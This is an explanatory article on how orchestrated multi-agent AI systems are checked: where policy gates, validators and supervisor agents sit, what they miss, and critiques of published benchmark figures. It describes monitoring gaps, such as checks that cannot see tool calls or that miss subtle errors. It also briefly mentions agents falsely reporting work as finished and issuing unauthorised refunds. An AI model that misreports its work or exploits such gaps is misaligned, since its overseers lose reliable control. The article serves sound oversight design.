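# Supervisor agents, policy gates and validation bottlenecks in orchestrated multi-agent systems

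## How an orchestrated system works and where it can be checked

An orchestrated multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share a job under the direction of one component, the orchestrator, which divides the work and combines the results. Companies use such systems for customer service, programming and research. Dividing the work means that each agent acts on what another agent has reported, so an early mistake can pass through several agents before anyone notices it. It also creates control points, which are places in the system where a person or a program can inspect, change, delay or stop work before it goes further.

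### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a refund service with an orchestrator and three workers, which are agents that each carry out one part of the task. One looks up orders, one checks for fraud and one makes payments. A customer writes that the headphones in order 4471 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The headphones cost $80, and the same order included a $100 speaker that works. Under the shop's rules, a customer gets back the price of the broken item within 30 days of delivery, and staff must approve any refund above $200.

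All four components are agents, which are language models that run in a loop of reading, deciding and acting through tools. The model produces only text, and surrounding software turns some of that text into actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this software scaffolding. The order-lookup worker, for example, cannot read the shop's database directly. It writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as `find_order(order_id=4471)`. Ordinary code runs the request and returns the answer to the model as text. Payments are also made through tool calls, but unlike lookups, which change nothing, they move money.

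Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three small equations:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

In this notation, $h_t$ is the agent's history at step $t$, and $\pi$ is the rule, in practice the language model, that picks the next action $\alpha_t$ from that history. $E$ is the environment (for example, the shop's database), $o_t$ is what it returns, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a design in which the loop ends when the model delivers a final output or replies without a tool call. An error or a cap on turns can also end it.

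The history grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history outgrows the window, the software cuts some of it. An instruction from early in a long conversation can disappear this way, and the agent then continues as if nobody had given it.

The orchestrator first turns the customer's message into a plan to look up the order, check for fraud and then pay. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes the general pattern, in which a central model decides on subtasks based on the request, delegates them to workers and combines their results. In simpler systems the orchestrator is an ordinary program that runs the same steps every time.

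The next step is the handoff, which is the transfer of a task or a result, with any accompanying text, from one agent to another. The orchestrator asks the lookup worker for the price and delivery date of order 4471. The worker calls its tool, receives a list of two items with a total, and replies that the order cost $180 and arrived 12 days ago. The reply is true but useless for the purpose, and the orchestrator never sees the item list because in many designs a worker passes back only its closing message. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, uses this design by default in its tutorial and warns that workers commonly make tool calls and then leave the results out of their final response.

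The fraud worker finds nothing suspicious. The orchestrator tells the payment worker to refund $180, the payment worker calls `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=180)`, and the customer receives $100 too much, even though no agent did anything absurd. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* includes an unauthorised refund among its examples of what an agent may do wrong.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, to mean that control moves to a specialist agent, which then writes the next reply to the user. In the alternative design, a manager calls specialists as tools and writes the reply itself, as the refund orchestrator does. Text passes between agents in both designs, and some of it may be lost, so the broad sense of "handoff" is more useful for deciding where to place checks.

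### Four arrangements

The refund service has a central orchestrator. Its workers exchange text with the orchestrator and never with each other, so every result passes through it. Kim and colleagues call this control point a validation bottleneck. It can stop errors, but it can also limit the speed of the whole system. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), points out that the central controller may also become a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues add that if the orchestrator divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, everything downstream suffers, and the workers generally cannot see enough of the whole task to notice.

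Workers can also run independently, without contacting each other, while an aggregator joins their outputs at the end. In the version that Kim and colleagues define, the aggregator puts the outputs side by side without comparing them. This is fast and suits a job whose parts do not depend on each other. The order lookup and the fraud check could run this way, but the payment needs both answers first.

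In a peer-to-peer arrangement, there is no central agent, and every agent can message every other. The agents typically discuss over several rounds until they agree. During these discussions, the fraud worker might ask the lookup worker which item was broken, and they might discover the $80 by accident. But there is no single point where someone can monitor all the messages. Ten agents have 45 channels between them ($n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ agents), while an orchestrator with ten workers has ten.

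A hybrid keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. The payment worker could, for example, ask the lookup worker for an item price without going through the orchestrator. A check at the orchestrator will miss that exchange. Qi and colleagues use the term "hybrid" slightly differently, for hierarchies that plan centrally at the top and leave the lower agents some freedom in carrying out the plan. Kim and colleagues measured the errors that the four arrangements let through and the extra work they create, and found that both vary considerably.

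### Five places for a check

The earliest place to check is the plan, a list of intended steps, before the orchestrator assigns any tasks. A check here can catch a plan that puts payment before the fraud check or leaves the fraud check out, and correcting the plan takes little work because no worker has started. It can't catch the $180, since no worker has looked up a price yet. Anthropic describes a simple version for writing tasks, in which a program tests an outline against certain criteria before a model writes the document.

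Messages between agents can also be checked. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists them as one of three channels through which errors enter a system and spread, along with an agent's interactions with tools and its retrieval of stored memories. Someone who read the lookup worker's message next to the customer's complaint could notice that the message concerns a whole order while the complaint concerns a pair of headphones. These messages are usually free text, and a simple rule can check little in a sentence like "the order cost $180", so the checker generally has to be a language model or a person.

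A tool call is much easier to check before it runs, because the request has a name and labelled fields, so a program can compare the amount with a limit. This is also the last moment before the money moves. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, explains why checks elsewhere are a poor substitute. In that kit, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check only for the agent that produces the final output. In the refund service, those checks would cover the customer's complaint and the closing apology, but not the `issue_refund` call. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. The check also needs the right rule. The shop's $200 limit is in the right place but allows the $180 refund, which a rule comparing the amount with the price of the broken item would have stopped.

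The orchestrator, or a separate checker, can also examine a worker's result before combining it with the others. This check covers finished work, whereas a check on messages may cover all the traffic, including instructions. A careful reviewer would send the lookup result back and ask for the item price. But the reviewer sees only what the worker returned, unless it can query the database itself. The lookup result has to be reviewed before the payment is made to prevent the overpayment, since a review of the payment worker's result can only detect it afterward.

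The last place to check is the final output, the reply to the customer. A check here can remove another customer's address or correct a promise the shop never made, but it comes too late to stop the refund, because the money has already been sent. The shop could instead have the orchestrator propose a decision and pay only after that decision has passed the check. The final check could then stop a wrong refund, but everyone would have to wait for it.

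Commercial tools divide the process differently. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for stating where checks run and what they do, has eight checkpoints: startup, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, output and shutdown. The checkpoint after a model call could cover the orchestrator's plan, since the plan is a model response that the software has not yet acted on. The guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting models and agents, have four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Neither list includes messages between agents, but the tool-call checks can cover that traffic where an orchestrator calls its workers as tools.

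### Supervisor agents, policy gates and validators

A supervisor agent watches other agents and intervenes in their work without doing any of the task itself. Lin and colleagues built one that can let an agent carry on, give it a hint, replace a faulty observation with a corrected one, or call in another agent to verify something. In the refund service, a supervisor agent might detect that the proposed refund covers a speaker as well as the headphones the customer mentioned, and send the lookup worker back for the item price.

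A policy gate is a set of executable rules that allows, refuses or escalates an action before it takes effect. The shop's $200 limit is an example. Microsoft's specification adds a fourth verdict, a warning. A gate that uses only fixed rules always gives the same verdict for the same input, but it can't account for anything outside the fields it receives.

A validator judges whether a piece of work is acceptable. It may be a language model, an automated test or a person. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends pairing a generator with a verifier when quality is critical and the criteria are explicit. If the validator is a person, the software must be able to wait for a decision. In OpenAI's kit, the run pauses before the tool call and returns the pending action with a saved state. After the application records an approval or rejection, the same run resumes where it stopped.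 OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions a person should review, at least until there is more reason to trust the agent.

These categories describe jobs, and one refund may involve several of them. If a customer asks for $240, the gate escalates the payment to a staff member, who then acts as the validator. An orchestrator that reviews its workers' results also acts as a validator.

Products name their components inconsistently. In LangChain and in *Use Supervisor Agent to create a coordinated multi-agent system*, from the data-software company Databricks, the "supervisor" is an orchestrator that assigns work to specialist agents and combines their answers. In OpenAI's guide, a "guardrail" can be a few lines of code or a whole agent. A component's label is therefore weak evidence of what it checks, or of whether it checks anything.

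### What checks get wrong and what they cost

A missed violation, or false negative, is bad work or a forbidden action that a check lets through, like the $180 refund passing under the $200 limit. A false rejection, or false positive, is acceptable work or a permitted action that a check stops ("positive" here means an alarm). For example, a fraud check that refuses anyone with five returns in a year will catch some cheats but also refuse a loyal customer who buys something every week and has made five returns.

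Making a check stricter usually means it misses fewer problems but blocks more acceptable content. Microsoft's troubleshooting notes for Foundry list an overly restrictive severity setting as one cause of blocked legitimate content. When several models vote on whether something is acceptable, Anthropic suggests considering both kinds of error when choosing how many votes to require.

The balance also depends on how rare violations are. If 20 of 1,000 refund requests break the rules, a check that misses one bad request in ten and stops one good request in twenty will stop 18 bad requests and let 2 through. It will also stop 49 of the 980 good requests, so nearly three-quarters of the requests it stops will be valid.

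Even a check that made no errors would have drawbacks, most obviously delay. The refund waits while a model reads it, and waits longer if it needs someone who is off duty. Some checks can run alongside the agent, which OpenAI suggests where a quick response matters more than avoiding wasted work. That is reasonable for drafting a reply but not for making a payment, since the money may have gone by the time the check finds a problem.

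The worker and validator can also get stuck in a loop. For example, the validator rejects the lookup result because the price is unclear, the worker looks again and reports $180, and the validator rejects it again. Reid and colleagues include conversational loops among the communication failures that can derail a task. A common remedy is to limit retries and then send the case to a person, though the unresolved case then waits in that person's queue.

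The last drawback is context churn, the repeated sending, summarising and rewriting of information as work passes between agents and their checkers. A checker starts with no information about the case, so some component has to send it text. Sending the whole history takes time and money and fills the checker's context window. For reviews of sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises sending the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. But it is hard to know in advance what the checker will need. In the refund case, it needed the item list, which the lookup worker had already left out.

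## The orchestrator's review of workers' results

The most common control point in an orchestrated system comes when a worker returns its result. The orchestrator already receives every result, so a developer can add a check there without adding another agent. The orchestrator compares the result with the task it set and with the other workers' findings, then accepts it, corrects it or assigns the work again.

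### From a worker's reply to a verdict

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, printed the full instructions for an orchestrator they built, which makes it possible to follow a review from start to finish. Their orchestrator is a single model that alternates between planning and reviewing. When planning, it reads a task board, which lists the subtasks, their status and their dependencies, and it assigns the subtasks whose prerequisites are complete. The workers then run. When reviewing, the model receives the description of one subtask together with the worker's reply, and has to choose one of four verdicts:

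- **Success:** the reply meets all the criteria, and the subtask is complete.
- **Retry:** a temporary fault, such as a network timeout or badly formatted output, spoiled the reply.
- **Needs refinement:** the work itself is wrong, for example because the worker misread the task or made an arithmetic mistake. The orchestrator has to explain what went wrong.
- **Failed:** the worker refused, broke a security rule or lacks the ability to do the task.

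After accepting a reply, the orchestrator summarizes it on the task board, and it sees only that summary when it next plans. In one published example, a user asks what share of a company's wholesale distribution is in Europe. One worker reads a table of regional figures, and the orchestrator reduces its reply to "Europe=4928, Total=12226". Another worker then calculates the answer, 40.31%. If the orchestrator had copied a digit wrongly, the second worker's answer would have been wrong even though its arithmetic was correct.

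The orchestrator must judge each reply strictly against the task it set. In the refund service, this review would accept the $180 because the worker supplied exactly what the orchestrator asked for. The request itself was wrong because it didn't name the headphones, and the orchestrator could discover that only by going back to the customer's complaint. Zhu and colleagues also instruct the model to treat intermediate results as true when planning, and to create verification tasks only after a clear sign of error. This prevents endless checking, but once the orchestrator has accepted a wrong number that looks normal, it may never check it again.

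A review also needs evidence beyond the worker's own report. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which a worker ends each attempt by reporting that it has finished, needs to do more, is blocked, considers the task infeasible or has crashed. Because a report of "done" may be false, a separate mechanism tests whether the output meets the task's criteria, whatever the worker reported. Another mechanism tracks the pattern of attempts, detects loops and suggests what to try next. The system needs both, since advice doesn't establish that the output is right and a test that catches wrong output may not help the worker improve.

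That design assumes that the checking mechanisms are reliable. The assumption is easier to defend when a checker can run a computer program than when a refund orchestrator only reads a sentence and decides whether it seems right.

### How many errors survive

A simple formula shows what a review can achieve. Suppose that each of $n$ workers makes an error with probability $p$, and that the orchestrator catches and removes an error with probability $d$, the catch rate. An error from a given worker then reaches the final result with probability $p(1-d)$. The chance that no worker contributes a surviving error is $1-p(1-d)$ multiplied by itself $n$ times, so the chance that at least one error survives is

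$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If four workers each err 10% of the time and no one reviews their results, $d$ is zero and the chance that at least one error survives is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. If the orchestrator catches 75% of errors, each worker's rate of surviving errors falls to 2.5%, and the chance falls to $1 - 0.975^4$, or 9.6%. Banu (2026) derives the same formula in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* and applies it to three agents writing code. In that example, a reviewer that catches half of the agents' errors reduces the failure rate from 27.1% to 14.3%.

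The benefit shrinks as the team grows. With ten workers and the same 75% catch rate, at least one error survives in 22% of jobs. To bring that down to 9.6%, the orchestrator would have to catch about 90% of errors while reading two and a half times as many results.

The formula assumes that workers' errors are independent and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch each one. Neither assumption is reliable when all the agents run on the same model. If four workers always made their errors together, at least one error would occur in 10% of unchecked jobs rather than the 34% the formula gives, so correlation among workers can make the formula too pessimistic. But workers that err together may also agree, and disagreement is one of the few signs an orchestrator has that something is wrong.

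A more serious problem arises if the orchestrator shares the workers' blind spots. It might catch 75% of errors in general but only 25% of the ones its own model tends to make. If all the workers' errors were of that kind, the 9.6% would rise to 27%.

There is some evidence that agents built on the same model share blind spots. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered the same question over more than one round. Teams built on a single model communicated better than mixed teams but more often failed to recover from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues suggest that such teams coordinate easily and leave shared assumptions unchallenged. The comparison covers only debates that failed, so it doesn't show what share of mistakes either kind of team catches.

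The formula also treats every caught error as a corrected one. In practice, the orchestrator usually sends the work back, and the second attempt may be wrong too. If the worker keeps trying until the orchestrator accepts something, with the same error and catch rates each time, the 9.6% rises to 10.4%. The formula also leaves out false rejections, which matter because an orchestrator that rejected everything would catch every error but never finish a job.

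### What central coordination achieved in tests

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four multi-agent arrangements described earlier (central, independent, peer-to-peer and hybrid). The revised version of their paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, instructions and computing budgets the same across arrangements. In the central system, an orchestrator could assign work to three workers and review their results for up to five rounds.

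On average, the single agent succeeded in 46.6% of tasks, the central system in 46.3% and the independent workers in 37.0%. An orchestrator therefore made up for almost all of the loss from splitting work among agents that never communicate, but it did no better than a single agent. These results varied widely between kinds of task.

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator and three workers | Relative change |
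|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among workers. One can read the news, another can search company filings and a third can assess operations, and the orchestrator can then compare their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an item from a limited stock of materials, and each step changes what is left for the next. Workers who share these steps have to keep updating each other on the stock. Kim and colleagues argue that, with a fixed budget, these messages take up text that a single agent could have used for reasoning.

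Their most robust finding is that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45% of tasks. The central system did worse than the single agent on all three benchmarks above that level. But it also did worse on the command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well below 45%, so a low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee a gain. The results for software repair and command-line work are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

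The models date from 2025, and current ones succeed much more often. If the 45% threshold still holds, adding an orchestrator and workers should now help less on tasks like these, though harder tasks would again leave room for improvement. In a follow-up on web research with three somewhat newer models, the central system still beat the single agent with all three, including by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2 and by 48% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash.

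Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The central system reduced context omissions, where an agent overlooks something already established, from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%. Logical contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Numerical drift, the build-up of rounding and conversion mistakes, fell least, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%.

This order makes sense for a reviewer that works by reading, because an orchestrator with all the results can notice that one ignores another but can find a slightly wrong number only by repeating the calculation. The reported reductions for omissions (66.8%) and numerical drift (24%) seem to use the top of each starting range. Using the bottom of each range would give about 47% and 12%. The central system also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8%.

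All this took more steps. The central system needed 27.7 turns per task on average, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and the single agent needed 7.2. Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 285%, and this is simply the increase in turns:

$$\frac{27.7 - 7.2}{7.2} \approx 2.85$$

The figure therefore doesn't mean that the central system cost 285% more or took 285% longer. Workers can run their turns at the same time, which saves time, although their results then wait for a single reviewer. Turns also vary in length. The paper reports that every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), but that the central system had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent. Since their success rates were nearly equal, both reports can be right only if the budget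 leaves out some of the text, perhaps the messages between agents.

### The claim that review cuts error amplification from 17.2 to 4.4

The best-known numbers from this research are for error amplification, which Kim and colleagues defined in a Google Research blog post of January 2026 as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They wrote that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while an orchestrator limited the amplification to 4.4, and they presented this as a safety benefit of the validation bottleneck.

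The factors of 17 for independent agents and 4.4 for the central system cannot mean that these systems gave that many times as many wrong answers as a single agent in these tests. The single agent failed in 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that failed every time would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

In the revised paper, Kim and colleagues clarify that the factors 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates, which come from analysing the text in the records of everything the agents wrote and did during a run. These estimates describe errors made during the run, many of which may never affect the answer. The factors for failures of whole tasks, calculated from average success rates, are much smaller. Independent workers failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the central system failed 53.7% of the time, practically as often as the single agent.

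Another result in the paper fits the smaller numbers better. Kim and colleagues found that systems whose agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. A system can't make fewer errors than a single agent and also multiply errors by 4.4, unless the two figures measure different things.

The trace-level factor also does not predict which configurations succeed. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each measured property contributes to success after accounting for the others. The term for error amplification had a p-value of 0.658, which means that an effect at least this large would appear about two times in three if amplification made no difference. A related term, which combined amplification with the single agent's success rate, was significant on its own but not after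 a correction for testing 19 terms at once. The regression was also poorly suited to detecting an effect, because the paper uses one fixed amplification value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks. This makes it hard to separate amplification from other differences between arrangements, such as central and peer-to-peer systems.

Banu warns against reading the published figures as estimates of $n$ or $d$. In the survival formula, three unchecked workers can at most triple the failure rate of one, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something else. The ratio of the two numbers is 3.9. Under the formula, review reduces failures by a factor of $1/(1-d)$ when errors are rare, so this ratio would imply a catch rate of 74%. Its closeness to the 75% in the example above is a coincidence.

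The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that splitting work among agents that never communicate was usually a bad idea and that adding an orchestrator usually helped. It is unclear how much of that help came from reviewing, because the orchestrator also divided the task, passed findings between workers and gave them further rounds to improve. Peer-to-peer agents, which had no central reviewer, succeeded in 47.7% of tasks, slightly more than the central system.

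### When the orchestrator is the weak point

The survival formula leaves out the orchestrator's own errors. The orchestrator checks workers' results, but there may be no check on a bad plan or a wrongly accepted result unless the developer adds a separate agent to watch the run or another check at a later step.

To find out how often this matters, Zhu and colleagues built four systems, for research reports, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the workers. They ran the systems on public benchmarks and attributed each failure by hand either to the orchestrator (bad planning or a bad choice of worker) or to a worker (bad use of a tool). The orchestrator caused 67.7% of failures on average. Its share was highest in the retrieval system, at 79.0%, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from workers.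 Even in the web-browsing system, where workers struggled with invalid image addresses and unexpected pages, the orchestrator caused most of the failures.

These are shares of the failures, not failure rates, and the way a review works raises the orchestrator's share. When a worker fails and the orchestrator recovers, the task succeeds and isn't counted. When the orchestrator notices the problem, rearranges the plan and then loses track of what it was doing, the failure may be counted as the orchestrator's even though a worker started it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that each corrected worker fault adds to the orchestrator's load. GPT-4o is also an old model. The 67.7% is good evidence that orchestrators can be a major source of failure, but a poor estimate of their share in a current system.

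A larger experiment by the same team suggests that an orchestrator can handle obvious breakdowns very well and still get the job wrong. The team tested more than 20 models as orchestrators of seven workers on 679 tasks, and inserted faults such as network timeouts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 out of 100 for choosing the right response to these faults, but completed only 29% of the tasks. The most successful orchestrator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44%. The standard was strict, since a task counted as complete only if every intermediate answer was right.

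*OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestration failures, suggests why. These failures are often silent, because a task sent to the wrong worker can still produce a plausible answer, whereas a timeout usually produces an error message. The $180 in the refund service is also an error that looks plausible. Tests that record only whether the final answer was right can't show which decision went wrong or how far the error spread.

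Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the growing history that the orchestrator has to read. They measure its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the orchestrator is sure which worker to call next and highest when all workers seem equally likely:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of choosing worker $i$. They model entropy over time as the sum of a fading wave, which represents initial confusion about the task, and a slowly rising curve, which represents the accumulating history. The fit is close, but it is weak evidence for their physical theory because the equation has six adjustable parameters and they fitted it mainly to the first six steps.

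In a simpler and more informative test, replacing the workers' replies with clean, correct evidence reduced the size of the fitted wave from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore seems to come from what the workers send it, which is another reason not to treat the two shares of blame as separate.

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger model fixes a weak orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 30.2% of steps right with a low reasoning setting and 25.1% with a high one, and the low setting used about 69% fewer tokens. They think long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' replies. In a small test by Kim and colleagues on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families, for example by 42% to 37% with Anthropic's models. These differences are small, but they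 give little reason to spend on the orchestrator first.

Another remedy is to give the orchestrator fewer decisions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that using a language model to control a workflow is a mistake in principle. A model samples each output from a range of possibilities, so it can make the wrong decision about what to do next, whether to repeat a step or when to stop, even if the correct choice is always the same. Ordinary code can make those decisions the same way every time. In the refund service, a program could always run the fraud check before the payment, and use a model only to read the complaint and judge the results.

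Reports from developers suggest that such basic control problems are common. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes 22.0% of the issues it examined as problems of orchestration and execution, such as a chain of agents that stopped after the first agent. Hard-coded control logic would prevent some of these failures, but it can't verify whether a worker's answer is true.

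The reviewer needs evidence to do that. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates they sampled, so success depended more on recovering from mistakes than on avoiding them. Putting one agent above the others made the group's answers swing back and forth less, but did not reduce the overall failure rate. Letting agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. These agents debated a shared question rather than dividing up a job, so the numbers may not carry over to an orchestrator, but access to evidence would probably help there too. In the refund service, the equivalent would be letting the orchestrator look up order 4471 itself.

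## Separate supervisor agents that intervene during a run

An orchestrator usually receives a worker's result only after the worker has finished, and by then the worker may have followed a dead end for dozens of steps. A separate supervisor agent, which does none of the task itself, can intervene sooner. But a supervisor model that reads every step would have to process a lot of text, and an interruption can derail an agent that was on the right track.

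### Deciding when to wake the supervisor

In their system, SupervisorAgent, Lin and colleagues addressed the first problem with a filter that uses no language model. After every step by any agent, a short program receives a record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output (the "observation") and any error. It runs three tests in order and activates the supervisor at the first one that applies. The settings below are for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools.

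| Reason to wake the supervisor | Test | What the supervisor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The step produced an error | Give guidance, correct the observation or run a verification |
| Possible inefficiency | Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve or give guidance |
| Overlong observation | More than 3,000 characters | Replace the observation with a cleaned version |

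If no test applies, the run continues without a review. Another test checks for the label that marks a worker's final report and, when the label is present, triggers the supervisor to condense the report for the orchestrator.

In the refund service, the search for order 4471 would not trigger the supervisor, because the tool call worked, the worker made it only once and the reply was short. The worker's final report would trigger it, but only to shorten the message saying that the order cost $180. The supervisor might notice the problem while shortening the message, but the filter would not prompt it to look for one.

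The filter responds to symptoms that simple code can recognise. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models triggered it more often, through basic mistakes such as badly formatted tool calls. They warn that stronger models may trigger it too rarely because their errors are subtler. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025. Current models probably trigger the error test less often, and it probably misses a larger share of their mistakes.

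### What the supervisor sees and does

When triggered, the supervisor receives the name of the agent under review, the overall task, that agent's assignment, its recent actions and a summary of its latest step. If the filter flagged possible inefficiency, the supervisor also receives a record of what all the other agents have done. It needs this extra context because repetition isn't always a fault. An agent that presses "page down" ten times may be stuck, or it may be reading a long table.

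The supervisor then chooses one of its four actions. Approving the step changes nothing. The supervisor appends guidance to the original observation, whereas a correction replaces the observation and includes a note that the supervisor changed it. If the supervisor requests verification, the agent that carries it out adds its findings to the observation. The supervisor's instructions forbid approval after an error. Lin and colleagues allow at most two pieces of guidance per assignment, so that the supervisor can't keep giving guidance to an agent that ignores it.

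None of the four actions blocks a tool call or ends the run. The filter receives a step's record after the tool returns its result, so if the payment worker has just refunded $180, SupervisorAgent can comment on the refund but can't prevent it.

For example, one GAIA question includes a photo of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat appears in a story that the harness maker published on 8 December 2022. In the supervised run, a search agent was paging through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to stop and search for the date instead. The supervisor later approved another step that the filter had flagged, and cut the search agent's report to 3% of its original length. The supervised system answered "bacon", while the unsupervised system gave up.

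This is weaker evidence for the supervisor than it seems. The unsupervised agents searched the RC Pets website, but the story was on the site of another brand, Ruffwear. Searching the RC Pets site more efficiently would not have found it, and none of the supervisor's published interventions corrected the brand. The supervised run may simply have started with a better reading of the photo.

### Fewer tokens but a longer run

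Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to a system built with smolagents, an open-source library for agents, and ran it on 165 GAIA questions with GPT-4.1. The success rate stayed at 50.91%, or 84 questions. Average token use per question fell by 29.68%, from 527,760 to 371,120.

The saving already accounts for the supervisor's own tokens. The other agents used 314,070 tokens per question and the supervisor used about 57,050, which is 15.4% of the supervised system's total. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15.45% over several settings. In one place they describe this as a share of the unsupervised system's tokens, but it is a share of the supervised system's tokens. The supervisor's use equals about 11% of the unsupervised system's tokens.

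The average time per question rose from 234 seconds to 321, an increase of 37.27% over the unsupervised system. It may seem odd that a system can process less text and take longer, but the reason lies in how agents use their history. An agent sends its history to the model again at every step, so a long web page that enters the history early adds to the cost of every later step. Suppose the page has $L$ tokens, the cleaned version has $s$, the supervisor reads $c$ tokens of other material, and the agent calls its model $k$ more times. Cleaning the page then saves

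$$k(L-s) - (L + c + s)$$

The first term is the text the agent no longer re-sends, and the second is what the supervisor reads and writes. If a page has 10,000 tokens, its cleaned version has 1,000, and the supervisor reads or writes 2,000 tokens of other material, cleaning saves 77,000 tokens when the agent makes ten more calls but adds 4,000 when it makes only one.

The agent waits while the supervisor works. Models also read text much faster than they write it, so a shorter history speeds up later steps only a little, while writing the cleaned version may take many seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token version takes 20 seconds, and four or five of them would account for the 87-second delay. Cost may fall less than token use, since many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

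Lin and colleagues switched off the supervisor's parts one at a time to see which mattered. Without the cleaning of long observations, the average time fell to 236 seconds, almost the same as with no supervisor, and the token saving fell to 15.96%. A developer who cares about speed could therefore turn cleaning off and still keep about half the token saving, and cleaning can also remove details that an agent needs later. Switching off error correction cut the time by 40 seconds, and switching off guidance cut it by 49. The three reductions add up to twice the total delay from the supervisor, so either the parts affect one another or the timings vary a lot between runs.

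Of 165 questions, the full system answered 84, compared with 79 without error correction, 80 without guidance and 82 without cleaning. Lin and colleagues conclude that correction and guidance are necessary for success. But a difference of five questions could easily be chance, and the system without any supervisor also answered 84.

The token saving also varied between runs. It was 16.62% when Lin and colleagues allowed two attempts at each question and 26.45% when they allowed three. If these figures are averages over all the attempts, the second attempt alone used about 407,000 tokens without the supervisor and 408,000 with it, so the supervisor saved no tokens on that attempt.

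Results on other benchmarks were mostly favourable, but the effects were smaller. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the supervisor reduced token use by 23.74% and the system solved one more problem. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, it reduced token use by 6.62%, but accuracy fell from 85.68% to 84.43%. Short tasks leave less history to re-send, which may explain some of the difference.

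The largest saving, 50.13%, came from 30 GAIA questions, the ten at each difficulty level that used the most tokens. The smolagents system used 1.45 million tokens per question on this subset, nearly three times its overall average, which suggests that Lin and colleagues picked the questions by that system's token use. If so, some of the questions probably used so many tokens by chance, and a second run would have used fewer even without a supervisor.

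### A comparison with AWorld's Guard agent

Lin and colleagues used the same 30 questions to compare SupervisorAgent with an existing supervisor. AWorld, an open-source agent framework, includes a Guard agent that steps in at key points, mainly to check facts.

| AWorld system | Questions answered | Average tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guard | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 155,239 | 665,000 |
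| Guard | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 353,738 | 1,179,000 |
| SupervisorAgent | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 224,480 | 612,000 |

Each system's score is only two questions from the next, so the experiment can't establish which one is more accurate. SupervisorAgent used 36.5% fewer tokens than Guard, but 45% more than AWorld with no guard. AWorld without a guard used far fewer tokens on these questions than the smolagents system did, and a supervisor can save less where there is less waste.

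The comparison also doesn't test the low-compute filter, because in AWorld, Lin and colleagues offered SupervisorAgent as a tool and instructed the working agent to call it while gathering information and reviewing its reasoning. This is easy to set up, but it relies on the agent that needs supervision to call the supervisor.

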